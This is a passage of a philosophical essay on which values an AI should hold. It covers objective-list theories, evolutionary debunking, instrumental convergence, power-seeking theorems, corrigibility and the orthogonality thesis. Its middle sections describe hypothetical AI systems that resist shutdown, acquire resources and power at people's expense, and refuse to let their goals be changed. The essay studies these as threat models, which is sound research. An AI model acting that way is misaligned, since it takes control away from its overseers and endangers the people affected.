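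In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), Dan Weijers reports that about five in six of the students he asked turned down the experience machine. But some gave reasons that had little to do with valuing reality, such as a fear that the machine might break.

People may also refuse because they prefer the life they already have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the case in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He told students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and asked whether they would want to leave. When their real life was that of a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. They split roughly evenly when he told them little about their real life, and also when he told them they were really rich artists living in Monaco.

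If contact with reality mattered most, far more of the students should have left. So refusing Nozick's offer is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears. But the Monaco result doesn't fit hedonism well either, since life as a rich artist sounds both pleasant and real, and about half the students still turned it down. They may have been attached to the life they knew and the people in it. The studies were small and asked students about an imaginary choice, so the percentages are not strong evidence.

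The machine is also a crude test of whether relationships matter for their own sake, because it removes friendship, achievement and knowledge all at once. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives a more precise case. A businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him and his community respects him. In fact his wife was unfaithful, his children only used him, and the community only pretended to respect him. Another man had exactly the same experiences, but his family really did love him. If the second life went better for the man who lived it, relationships must have value apart from the happiness they bring. Hedonists have to say that the two lives were equally good. They can explain our reluctance to agree by pointing out that deception usually ends in misery, so we are quick to think it bad even when it causes none. This explanation is possible, but accepting it means giving up a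 judgment that many people find more certain than hedonism.

### Is the list an arbitrary heap?

Anyone who accepts happiness and friendship as separate goods is close to holding an *objective-list theory*, the view that several things are good for a person whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. A common objection is that nothing unites the items on such a list or explains why it includes them and not others.

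Ross faced this objection about duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, H. W. B. Joseph complained in 1931 that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations". Forty years later, Rawls objected that rational discussion ends if we have several basic principles and no way to weigh them against one another. Ross replied that loyalty to the facts is worth more than a tidy structure. Moore had defended having several basic goods in much the same way, arguing that the truth need not be as symmetrical as we would like.

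Ross began with seven duties, then folded justice and self-improvement into a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which left five. He stopped there because he thought a shorter list would misdescribe what we owe people. Critics can challenge such a list by trying to show that one item reduces to another or that an item is missing.

In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Roger Crisp clarifies the dispute by separating two questions that a theory of well-being may answer. An *enumerative* theory lists the things that are good for people, and an *explanatory* theory gives the reason why they are good. Two people could agree that knowledge is good for us but disagree about why. A perfectionist would say that it develops our nature, while an objective-list theorist would say that it is good because it is knowledge.

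Guy Fletcher uses the distinction to defend lists in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013). His own list contains achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. A list of six goods is no more arbitrary than the hedonist's list of one, because every explanation of value has to stop somewhere. If we ask why pleasure is good for us, the hedonist has to say that it just is, and an objective-list theorist says the same about friendship.

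This answers the charge that lists, unlike other theories, leave their items unexplained, but Rawls's complaint about weighing remains. Someone who recognizes only pleasure can ask which option contains more of it. With six goods, we also have to decide how much friendship is worth how much achievement, and a bare list gives no way to do this. Ross thought there were no general rules for weighing duties and that we have to judge each case. He may be right about ordinary life, but without such rules a list is hard to use as an instruction to a machine, however well justified each item is.

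### Could evolution explain the whole list away?

Each of these approaches relies at some point on what people value, which natural selection has helped to shape. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain why this could be a problem, using an example based on Richard Joyce's work. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true. In an *evolutionary debunking argument*, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it would have helped to shape what we value whether or not those things are actually valuable.

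Sharon Street gave the most discussed version in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She argues against realism, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. For example, people tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return kindness. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might care much less about our own survival and more about the community's.
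2. Realists must say either that there is no relation between these evolutionary pressures and the truths about value, or that there is one.
3. If there is no relation, evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if they had ended up mostly correct. Reflection can't be relied on to fix this, because we examine each of our values in the light of others that evolution also influenced.
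4. If there is a relation, realists have to explain it. They might say that ancestors who could perceive truths about value left more descendants. Street thinks this is poor science. A simpler explanation is that certain attitudes led our ancestors to do things that helped them reproduce, and this would work just as well if there were no such truths.
5. On either option, then, realism is in trouble.

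Street does not conclude that nothing matters. She takes the argument as a reason to give up realism and keep our values.

Some realists accept that our ancestors did not perceive truths about value but deny that any match between our values and those truths must then be a coincidence. David Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution favoured creatures that valued whatever helped them survive, so it would have pushed their values roughly toward the truth without their perceiving it. Critics object that Enoch assumes a truth about value in order to defend our knowledge of such truths. He can answer that we cannot show our eyesight to be reliable without trusting some of the things we see. This seems fair, but Enoch's account gives some support to security and cooperation, which help people survive, and less to the enjoyment of beauty.

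Other critics say debunking arguments prove too much, because similar reasoning would undermine many beliefs that have nothing to do with value. Dale and Saad also think the broadest debunking arguments are probably the least plausible. If accepting an argument would require us to abandon a large part of what we believe, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument.

Street's own alternative is *constructivism*, which Dale and Saad describe as the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from the moral attitudes people actually have. They compare moral facts to facts about etiquette. Nobody thinks evolution debunks table manners, because different attitudes would have made different manners correct. If values work like this, evolution shaped the moral truths along with our beliefs about them.

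However, constructivism doesn't protect every value on a list. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If that person would give up the belief after reflecting on all the facts, including its evolutionary origins, the belief is false even by constructivist standards. Constructivism is also itself a claim about what morality is, and evolution shaped the people who believe it, so the original worry may apply to their belief in constructivism too.

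### Pain and partiality to kin

A debunking argument might also undermine some values more than others, and partiality to kin looks especially vulnerable. Because relatives share many genes, natural selection would favour animals that helped their relatives, whether or not relatives deserved more help than others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer similarly argue that evolution undermines self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone's good.

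Evolution also explains very well why we mind pain, since animals that didn't mind injuries would have left fewer offspring. The badness of pain may still seem safer because we feel it directly, and someone with a burned hand doesn't seem to need a theory to know that something bad is happening to them. But if a convincing evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a value, it discredits both values.

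Natural selection readily explains why I care about my own pain and my child's, but not so easily why I would care equally about the pain of a stranger on another continent. Impartial concern might therefore escape the evolutionary argument, but it usually starts from the thought that my own pain is bad and extends that thought to the pain of others. If evolution discredits the starting point, it also weakens the case for the extension. Street denies that pain escapes her dilemma. A realist who treats pain as a special case has to maintain that experience reveals its badness and doesn't merely cause us to avoid it.

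Friendship and family could still belong on the list even if we are biased in how much we care about our own relatives. An impartial observer could value everyone's close relationships and still think that people do too little for strangers.

### Choosing values for an AI

Debunking arguments could matter for AI even if they are unsound. Dale and Saad describe an engineer whose values are correct but who has misleading evidence that their evolutionary origins debunk them all. It would still seem wrong for her to ignore that evidence and build her values into a powerful system. She also can't avoid the problem by telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment, and a global debunking argument would apply to it too.

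Arguments against particular values leave the engineer more options. The engineer might correct those values, rely on others that the arguments don't undermine, or use the AI only where the doubtful values don't matter. It also matters how wrong our values are likely to be, because an AI that follows roughly correct values might still do tolerably well.

She then has to decide how to act under the remaining uncertainty. On one view, she should act on the moral theory she finds most credible. A debunking argument would then affect what she should do only if it changed which theory she found most credible. Dale and Saad object that this rule ignores how much is at stake if that theory is wrong. Alternatively, she could weigh the options by their value under each theory and how likely each theory is to be true. But this requires comparing value across theories, and it is not clear how to do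 that.

Aiming at human preferences doesn't avoid the problem. People might want an AI to take the evolutionary origins of their values into account, and a procedure like coherent extrapolated volition would then have to do so. Debunking could also change whose preferences count. If people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, that would weaken the case for excluding digital minds' preferences.

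Training an AI to revise its values in response to these arguments would also be risky. According to one argument that Dale and Saad discuss, our favouritism toward our own species comes from tribal tendencies. An AI that learned to accept this argument might also reject everything else that came from those tendencies, including well-founded beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

Dale and Saad therefore think an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little, provided that humans can correct it later. A bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a good response would not make a dangerous AI safe. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when a majority, or perhaps all of them, agreed. In their example, three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who believes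 in duties that don't depend on consequences) and a defender of common-sense morality. They receive fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in exchange for a slightly larger budget. A single no vote blocks the killing. Dale and Saad offer this as a sketch and do not report running it. The proposal assumes that the members would not all be misled by the same argument, which is uncertain for three copies of one model, and that doing nothing for a while is safer than acting.

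## Do core values differ in kind from instrumental goals such as acquiring resources?

People often want power and security as a means to something else, as a company wants iron ore, even though Frankena counted both as final values. If wanting friendship is a different kind of goal from wanting ore, we might be able to predict that an AI would seek resources even if we had no idea whether it would value friendship. That prediction becomes less reliable if the two kinds of goal blend into each other.

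### The case for a difference in kind

An instrumental goal depends on beliefs about what leads to what, so it lapses when someone achieves the end, the means stops working or a better means appears. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* points out that people usually don't drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. The trip would also lose its point if a neighbour brought some round. Friendship doesn't lapse like this. If a new acquaintance offered equally good conversation and the same help with moving house, few people would conclude that they no longer needed their old friend.

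The difference also shows up when we add values together. Suppose a cake is worth 10 to a baker, who needs cocoa, eggs and an oven to make it. If any one of these were missing, there would be no cake, so each seems to be worth 10. Adding all three to the cake gives 40, but the baker gets only one cake, worth 10. *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains that an event's instrumental value depends on what comes after it, while its final value does not. A sum of instrumental values may therefore count the same good several times.

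A list of core values can contain the same mistake. If security matters only because it protects health and friendship, scoring all three separately counts some of the health and friendship twice.

An AI that learned human values by watching what people do could also confuse means with ends. For example, many people spend two hours a day commuting, and an AI that concluded they value commuting for its own sake might try to help by making the journey longer.

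### Why agents with different goals want the same things

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special precautions. It can't win games while it is off, and extra computers would help it win more. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", a word that Bostrom (2012) finds misleading in *The Superintelligent Will*. Most people have a reason to file their tax returns but no drive to do so. They file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with almost anything else they want.

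Bostrom generalized the idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- *survival*, because an agent that still exists can keep working toward its goal
- *keeping its present final goals*, because an agent whose goals have changed will stop working toward the old ones
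- *greater intelligence*, because it leads to better decisions
- *better technology*, because it gets more out of the same materials
- *resources*, because almost any project uses matter and energy

Agents can want the same means and still be rivals. A conservation trust might want to cover a valley with trees while a mining company wants to dig it up. For now, both want the deed to the valley, money for lawyers and friends on the local council, which puts them in competition. A second trust that also wanted the valley wooded would have no quarrel with the first, since it wouldn't matter which of them owned the land. An AI could share our interest in land and security only in the way that the mining company shares the trust's interest in the deed.

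An AI with a modest final goal may still use a lot of resources. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if the AI can get resources without sacrificing anything and has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop. Bostrom also describes cases where the thesis applies less strongly. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence of its own, and an agent that can't easily gather resources may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort.

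### The power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its actions determine, perhaps with some element of chance, which state comes next. A reward function R gives each state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. V\*(s) is the most reward, on average, that an agent could collect starting from state s. They define the power of a state as

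POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Power is therefore the ability to achieve many different goals well. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control where it starts, and the fraction (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets the same random reward forever, which averages 1/2, so the dead end has a power of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either chooses the better one. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so its starting state has a power of 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the power is 9/10.

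The main results show which actions are best under most reward functions. Suppose an agent could end up permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being shut down, and cares only about where it ends up. If we assign ten different rewards to these states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orders. In the rest, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. The proofs rely on reordering rewards in this way. If one action leads to a copy of everything that another leads to, plus other outcomes, then the first action is best under at least as many reward functions as the second.

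These theorems show that an agent can have a reason to keep its options open without a human-like desire for power. But the claim about "most reward functions" counts possible functions, and developers don't choose among them at random. For example, an agent that gets its highest reward from being shut down will shut down. The theorems also assume that agents choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many imperfect ways of choosing, provided that changing the agent's goal, or some other setting, can redirect it toward different outcomes. This extension still doesn't show which goals training will produce. The basic model also has only one decision-maker, so a further argument has to show that an AI would gain its options at our expense.

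### Gallow's challenge

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that *having* resources would be useful to an agent with the claim that *pursuing* them would be rational. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't trying to become one, because he cares more about the time it would take. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would just delay the milk by stockpiling resources first. Gallow also points out that we can't say acquiring resources would have little downside for a superintelligence without assuming something about what it wants, because a downside is something the agent doesn't want.

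To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes we know nothing about her desires. He assigns a random desirability to every way the world might turn out, without favouring any in advance. In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring her far more resources.

The result changes when Sia chooses in stages. Suppose she is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and taking one ends the game. She should take the first prize only if she likes it more than all nine others, so nine times out of ten she will wait. This reasoning resembles that of Turner and colleagues, and Gallow accepts that Sia would be biased toward actions that leave her more choices later.

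He finds two other biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and in many situations she is more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In a simple case, keeping her desires lets her choose between two outcomes, while changing them always leads to a third. If each of the three is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

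None of these is a bias toward survival or resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. The bias toward having more choices would make her more likely to play. Gallow also stresses that a bias can make an action more likely without making it likely. People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

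Even the bias toward keeping one's goals is controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. Rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it still has. This may be right about what rationality requires, but a machine that scores its options by its present goals, like Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, would still give a low score to having those goals replaced.

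How much Gallow's argument reassures us depends on whether a superintelligence's desires would be random. If companies train AI systems to carry out large, long-term projects, those systems may well end up with goals for which money and computers are useful. Resource-seeking would then be likely because of how the systems were trained, not because nearly every possible mind would do it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar middle position. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may not predict much, because we can't always say which of two options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

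Other critics doubt that wanting power would lead an AI to seize it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. This is true of states, but it is reassuring about AI only if the AI also cares a little about people, and a misaligned AI might not.

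Instrumental convergence still supports a conditional prediction that an AI with large goals and easy ways to gather resources will probably gather them. We can make this prediction without knowing what the AI ultimately wants, because resources are useful for many different goals. We can't use the same reasoning to predict that the AI will value friendship for its own sake.

### Are instrumental goals friendlier?

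Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, also see a difference in kind, but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They imagine someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. This person wouldn't mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But on the way out to buy cocoa, they would take care not to smash the eggs, because the cake needs eggs too. Instrumental goals therefore have built-in limits, since there is no point in pursuing one in a way that undermines the other subgoals.

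These limits are more extensive in a restaurant. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so the chef avoids using up ingredients or breaking tools that any dish might need. The chef also puts the eggs back where other chefs expect them, doesn't take all the clean plates and counter space that every dish needs, and wipes down the counter for whoever uses it next. Wentworth and Lorell note that this looks a lot like *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that doesn't get in people's way and lets them understand and correct it.

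They see one gap in the argument. These chefs all want the same restaurant to succeed, but a chef might be willing to make trouble for a taxi driver in another city. Their solution relies on instrumental convergence. If nearly everyone's projects depend on the same few things, an agent that avoids interfering with those things will mostly avoid interfering with anyone. They then suggest building an AI with no final goals, which would pursue every goal in the careful way the chef bakes a cake.

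But an AI that could run its own power stations, factories and repairs would need nothing from humans. It would still be careful with whatever its subgoals depended on, such as energy, metal and working computers. It would have no such reason to be careful with crops or breathable air, because machines need neither. Humans would be in the position of the taxi driver. Their position would be worse if they were also the AI's rivals. A chef shouldn't smash a colleague's eggs, but a rival may gain from the other side's losses, as the mining company may get the valley sooner if the conservation trust goes bankrupt.

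Wentworth and Lorell's ideal AI would respect other people's subgoals even when it had nothing to gain. It would then be protecting people because it cared about leaving room for their projects, and this concern would work much like a final value. Even so, the rule "leave people the things that most projects need" may be easier to build into an AI than a complete list of human values, and people who had those things could look after their own friendships. Wentworth and Lorell suggest training systems to work alongside many others on shared goals and seeing what happens, but they report no results. Until there are some, Bostrom's warning applies: an AI that treats people well because it is useful to do so will stop as soon as it expects to do better by other means.

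### Means that become ends

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people often come to want a means for its own sake. This challenges the case for a sharp difference between core values and instrumental goals, which assumes that people keep means and ends apart. Money is originally worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it can be stronger than their desire to use it. Mill said the same about power and fame. He thought all three began as means to happiness and became part of it, so that just having money would make a person who loves it happy.

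In *Personality* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that this is a general feature of adult motivation, which he called *functional autonomy*. In one example, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a rich banker who no longer needs the income, but he still longs for the sea. Allport concluded that where a motive came from does not determine what keeps it going.

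John Dewey went further in *Theory of Valuation* (1939). He denied that we can judge an end without considering the means to it, because the means have other effects that we also care about. His example is Charles Lamb's comic story in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down another house whenever they want more. The pork is just as tasty, but this is a foolish way to get it. Dewey also thought that an end, once reached, becomes a means to whatever comes next.

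Dewey's observation describes sensible people well, but it doesn't rule out final values. The villagers are foolish because they also want somewhere to live. An AI that wanted nothing but roast pork, and had an endless supply of houses and pigs, would be making no mistake by its own standards. So weighing an end against what it takes to achieve it protects only what the agent already cares about.

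The AI researcher Richard Ngo uses an analogy with genes to question the distinction between core values and instrumental goals. Plants hardly ever lose the genes for chlorophyll because those genes came early and many later genes evolved to work with them, so it is hard to replace them without breaking everything that depends on them. Someone who noticed only that they persist might mistake them for what evolution is ultimately "for" and see all other genes as means to pass them on. Ngo thinks human values develop in a similar way. A child starts with a few simple wants and finds strategies for satisfying them. Some of these strategies become goals themselves, and new strategies develop around those. A goal may then seem final only because so much else depends on it.

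This fits Allport's sailor, but not everyone. Many people work at a job for forty years without coming to love it, while others love music the first time they hear it. The analogy also doesn't show that we should welcome values forming this way. A charity's staff may start seeking donations in order to feed people and end up caring mostly about donations, which its founders would have prevented if they could. A machine that was better than people at keeping its instrumental goals subordinate to its core values might be less prone to such drift, and then the sharp distinction between the two would describe it better than it describes us.

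Korsgaard's distinction between ends and intrinsic goods still applies when a means has become an end. She points out that people may value a beautifully enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but only if it is also useful for frying, so its value as an end depends on its usefulness. Mill's miser wants money as an end, but that doesn't make money good in itself.

### Security and power

The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values* notes that a thing can be valuable both for itself and for what it leads to. This is much of the reason security and power are hard to classify. Savings in the bank are a means, because they could pay for a new boiler, but they also bring peace of mind and let their owner settle in one town and make plans with friends years ahead. "Security" covers all of these, and people may want some of them for their own sake and others only as means.

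An agent may value survival in itself or only as a means to another goal, and the difference can affect its choices. Bostrom observes that people seem to place some final value on their own survival. An AI might place none on its own survival and still try to keep running to finish its work. Because software can copy itself, such an AI might let one copy be deleted without resisting, as long as another continued with the same goal. Few people would accept death on the condition that a copy of them lived on. Two agents that both want to survive may therefore make the same choices only while no copies are available.

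Power divides in a similar way. Some rulers would refuse a comfortable, safe exile because they want to be in command for its own sake. Schwartz's definition of power fits this desire because it includes control over people. Turner and colleagues define power as having many options, which doesn't require controlling anyone. People sometimes value options for their own sake too. A guest who slept soundly might still object on learning that the host had locked the bedroom door. An interest in having options is a much better candidate for a core value than a desire to rule, because everyone can have options at once but not everyone can be in charge.

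### The role of a goal and its subject matter

The arguments on both sides are easier to reconcile if final values and instrumental goals differ in the role a goal plays in an agent, not in what the goal is about. In the penicillin calculation, the sister's life had its own utility, while the drug was valuable only for its effect on the probabilities. The mathematics would also allow these roles to be reversed. An AI could hold iron as a final value, piling up ore and refusing to use or spend any of it. Another AI could treat friendship purely as a means. It might remember birthdays and listen patiently because people who like it give it money, then stop replying when it found an easier source of funds. Until then, people who met both AIs would probably like the second one better.

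We can test whether a goal is final or instrumental by changing what it leads to and seeing whether the agent still pursues it. Allport's banker still wants to go to sea when he no longer needs the wages. The CoinRun experiment worked in much the same way, since moving the coin showed what the agent had learned to pursue. But it might not be possible to safely arrange the change needed to test a powerful AI's most important goals. The test may also give mixed results, because people have goals that they would give up under some changes but not others, and a trained network may have nothing that corresponds neatly to a utility function. For such agents, it makes more sense to ask how much would have to change before they dropped a goal than to insist that every goal is either final or instrumental.

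What a goal is about still affects whether it is likely to be a core value or an instrumental goal. Energy and materials are useful for far more projects than a lasting friendship with one particular person is. An AI might find friendship useful while it depended on people, but it would value a friend for the friend's own sake only if its training or reasoning had led it to.

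## Would a more intelligent AI reach the same core values by reasoning?

People sometimes come to care about something by thinking about it. For example, someone might read an argument about animal suffering, find no flaw in it, and give up meat despite still liking the taste. An AI that reasons far better than people might likewise come to value happiness and friendship, even if its training never gave it those values. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't count on this happening.

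### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant mind could exist that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid and could rewrite itself might not stay intelligent for long.

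David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act supports the thesis. Knowing that a glass contains poison keeps people from drinking it only because they want to live. On this view, an AI could correctly believe that cruelty is wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it.

Bostrom doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, an AI could have a desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it could be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Engineers might also build a system so alien that nothing inside it works like a belief or a desire.

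Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain that will come on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be intelligent and might, for example, schedule his dental surgery with great foresight. This reply protects the thesis only because Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out the ability to judge ends. No definition can settle whether the AI systems people build will also have that ability.

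### From possible to likely

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they chose. It also doesn't favour bad goals, since it equally allows for a superintelligence devoted to friendship. To predict that an AI will lack human values, we need the stronger claim that most systems people are likely to build would lack them.

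Yudkowsky and Soares make this stronger claim in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They accept that designers who knew how could build an AI with any number of human-like values. But they think many different kinds of mind would perform well in training and very few of these would be good for us, so developers who race ahead are extremely unlikely to get a good one by luck. This argument depends on the assumption that training doesn't favour human-like minds.

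*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a different doubt, about whether an intelligent agent could have one overriding goal. It argues that because an astronomical number of steps might lead to any given goal, intelligent agents rely on many values to pick out the few steps worth considering. On this view, an AI obsessed with paperclips would never get beyond a small niche. This may be a good reason to doubt that anyone will build a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, but an AI can have many values without having any of ours. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one that wants 200 different things, including an inhuman kind of symmetry and computer code that uses memory elegantly.

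### If moral truths motivate whoever grasps them

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered the more hopeful possibility that an intelligence explosion would also make machines much more moral. This would follow if a fully rational being would be moral, a view associated with Kant, and if more intelligent machines are also more rational. It might not follow if Hume was right that reason alone doesn't determine what a being values.

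The hopeful argument needs several premises, and a critic has to reject only one of them.

| Premise | Who can reject it, and why |
|---|---|
| Some moral truths hold for every agent, whatever it wants | Street, who thinks truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who do the valuing |
| A sufficiently intelligent AI would grasp them | Bostrom, who allows that an AI could plan perfectly and lack whatever ability this takes |
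| Anyone who grasps them has some motivation to act on them | Hume, who thinks motivation also requires a desire |
| This motivation is strong enough to defeat the AI's other goals | Bostrom, who allows that a standing desire could override it |
| The truths favour preserving core human values | Anyone who thinks morality might favour replacing humans with happier minds |

Defenders have a good answer to doubts that an AI would grasp moral truths. Moral reasoning is one of the fields in which a superintelligence should outperform people, and it uses skills that are useful elsewhere, such as spotting inconsistencies and working out how a situation looks to someone else. A machine that could win difficult court cases should also be able to follow an argument about fairness.

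The premises about motivation are harder to defend. People who believe they ought to visit a lonely relative often stay at home. *Internalists*, who hold that a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, can say that these people are motivated to visit but that other desires outweigh this motivation. In that case, an AI's other goals might outweigh its moral motivation too. Some internalists might say instead that a person with no motivation to visit hasn't really made the judgement. Then an AI might never make moral judgements in their sense, even if it could predict exactly what a wise person would say about any case.

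In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung rejects the argument from moral realism and internalism. He expects that a superintelligence whose final goals were bad for humanity would usually keep them, however good it was at moral judgement. He also offers tentative reasons why orthogonality would hold for a superintelligence built with methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning. If he is right, his conclusion tells us more about the future than Bostrom's thesis does, because it concerns minds that people might actually build.

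### Can an AI reason about its own final goals?

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) offers some hope that an AI would reach ethical values by reasoning about its own goals. Human-friendly goals seem too complex for programmers to write down, so an AI would have to learn them, and learning a complex final goal would in effect require it to reason about its own goals and make them fit together. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. Bostrom himself suggests that programs able to copy themselves and swap memories might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. If a superintelligence had no principled reason to count its own later goals and ignore everyone else's, its reasoning about goals could turn out to be ethical reasoning.

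The argument doesn't apply to an AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips, because that goal is already coherent. Blurred boundaries between agents also may not help humans much. Two copies of an AI might treat each other's goals as their own because the goals are the same. But a woman's wish to keep her old friends would still differ from the copies' goals, even if the boundary between the copies were unclear.

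Petersen did not claim that his argument offered much comfort, and in *Machines learning values* (2020) he calls that comfort "pretty cold". The later paper also discusses a problem with the idea that an AI could learn a final goal at all. Learning requires a standard to measure mistakes against. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, came to value its queen, but only as a means to winning. Likewise, if an AI revised a supposedly final goal to meet some further standard, meeting that standard would be its real final goal.

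One way around this is to give the AI a fixed final goal that it doesn't yet fully understand. Bostrom's example is an AI whose goal is to realize the values that someone has described in an envelope. It considers many possible utility functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one. If it gives a 3% chance to U₁ and a 17% chance to U₂, it scores a possible world w as

0.03 × U₁(w) + 0.17 × U₂(w) + …,

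and it changes the weights as it learns more about the author. If the envelope described human values, the AI could work out what they were by reasoning, but only because someone had pointed it toward them from the start.

The AI might also be tempted to interpret the envelope conveniently, because its plans would seem more successful if it settled on values that were easy to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, and compares it to deciding that we never wanted the grapes we can't reach.

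### The titanium-cube pill

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a settled goal wouldn't change it even if it saw how pleasant life would be with another one. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes, and ask whether anyone could persuade it to become a mind that pursues happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy after the change and would never want to go back. It also predicts that it would use some of its resources for happiness, leaving fewer for cubes. It declines because it judges every choice by how many cubes would result.

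Suppose an AI scores futures only by how many cubes they contain. If it stays as it is, it will produce 1,000 cubes and no happiness. If it changes, it will produce 600 cubes and 500 units of happiness. The AI scores these futures at 1,000 and 600, and raising the happiness to 5,000 units would not change either score.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine the reverse offer, a pill that would make you obsessed with titanium cubes. After taking it, you would plead not to go back to caring about your own happiness, because then there would be fewer cubes. Hardly anyone would see that plea as a reason to take the pill.

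This explains why a description of joy would not tempt the cube-maker. But in this argument, every change of values is like the effect of a pill. The farmer's son thinks he noticed a fact he had been ignoring, not that something merely altered him. A moral realist can say that the cube-maker might make a similar discovery about cubes. The pill example shows that foreseeing one's later approval of a change is not enough to justify it, but ruling out such a discovery requires Hume's view or one of Bostrom's alternatives to it.

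Unlike the cube-maker, people also have wishes about their own values. Many would like to be kinder, and some might take a pill that made them care more about strangers. Bostrom counts such wishes among the reasons an agent might have to change its final goals. Another is that if it valued keeping its promises for their own sake, others would trust it enough to make deals. An agent might also drop part of a goal that takes more resources to store than it is worth. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that survival can help with one goal without helping with an agent's goals taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. An AI that wanted cubes might therefore give them up if it also wanted to be guided by whatever was really good, but it would need to have that second wish already.

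### Does rationality require an AI to keep its goals?

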